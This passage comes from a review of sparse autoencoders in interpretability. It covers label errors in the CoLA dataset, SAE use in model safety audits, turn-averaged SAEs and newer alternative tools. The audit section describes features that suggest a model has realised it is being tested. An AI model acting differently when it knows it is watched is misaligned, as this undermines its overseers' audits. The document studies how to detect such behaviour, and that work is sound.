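- In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the official label on 25%.

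The researchers later found the same faults without an SAE, by reading the texts that a logistic regression scored highest. This weakens the case for SAEs but doesn't remove it, because they already knew there were faults to find. An SAE also separates the cues that a classifier combines into one score, so researchers can inspect features one at a time.

On the full set of corrected labels, the CoLA feature and logistic regression were about equally accurate. The feature seemed to do considerably better on the mislabelled sentences, but that test is biased because a classifier that had learned the faulty labels perfectly would get all of them wrong, while random guessing would get half right.

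Peng and colleagues' distinction between discovery and detection is persuasive, but they drew it after the results were known. Discovery is also harder to score, because nobody can count what a method missed without a list of the right answers. An SAE can suggest only concepts for which it has features, so a search that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence of absence.

### Audits of deployed models

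Safety audits are a natural use for a discovery tool because auditors don't know in advance what is wrong. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes the company's usual procedure. Researchers find conversations in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important features active in them, and investigate those features further. Some features suggest distress, and others suggest that the model has realised it is being tested. The researchers can use the features as probes on other conversations or trace them in attribution graphs. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features.

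This use has a different standard of success from the AxBench test, because an auditor can discard 99 useless features if the hundredth leads to a real problem that other experiments confirm. The drawback is the number of feature activations the auditor has to look through. If 50 features are active per token, a 1,000-token reply has 50,000 activations, and most concern syntax or particular words.

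Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, tried to reduce the number of active features per reply with turn-averaged SAEs. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages, so an entire reply has only about as many active features as a single token has in an ordinary SAE. They trained a turn-averaged SAE and an ordinary one on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a million chat conversations.

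In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared turn-averaged features with ordinary SAE features on many turns and preferred the turn-averaged ones as a complete description 77% of the time. It picked the right turn from ten 74% of the time using turn-averaged features and 95% of the time using ordinary ones, which often refer to specific words in the text. Averaging therefore seems to give a better summary but lose detail, so an auditor searching for a rare phrase would want the ordinary SAE.

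These early results don't include a comparison with an obvious alternative, a language model that reads the conversation and summarises it without an SAE. Such a model would probably detect that 95 contains a 9. To be useful in an audit, turn-averaged features need to reveal something about the model that a careful reader of the transcript would miss.

### Practice in late 2026

Lamsiyah and colleagues give practical advice that fits most of this evidence. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. For control, they suggest trying directions taken straight from the activations before training a dictionary. An SAE makes more sense when researchers want to explore or can reuse one set of features for many questions.

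Large organisations have continued to train dictionaries. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope came out after the March 2025 report, and Anthropic still uses SAEs in its audits. Neuronpedia announced more SAEs in May and June. Commercial use looks less secure. Goodfire withdrew its SAE demo interface and the accompanying API in February 2026 without giving a reason.

SAEs now also have competition in exploratory work from two newer tools, neither of which requires a dictionary of features. Natural language autoencoders, which Neuronpedia introduced in May 2026 in collaboration with Anthropic, turn an activation vector into a written description and try to rebuild the vector from that text. The Jacobian lens, which followed in July, uses derivatives between a model's layers to translate an intermediate vector into words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce.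 Barez and colleagues discuss it alongside older methods that interpret activations using the model's vocabulary.
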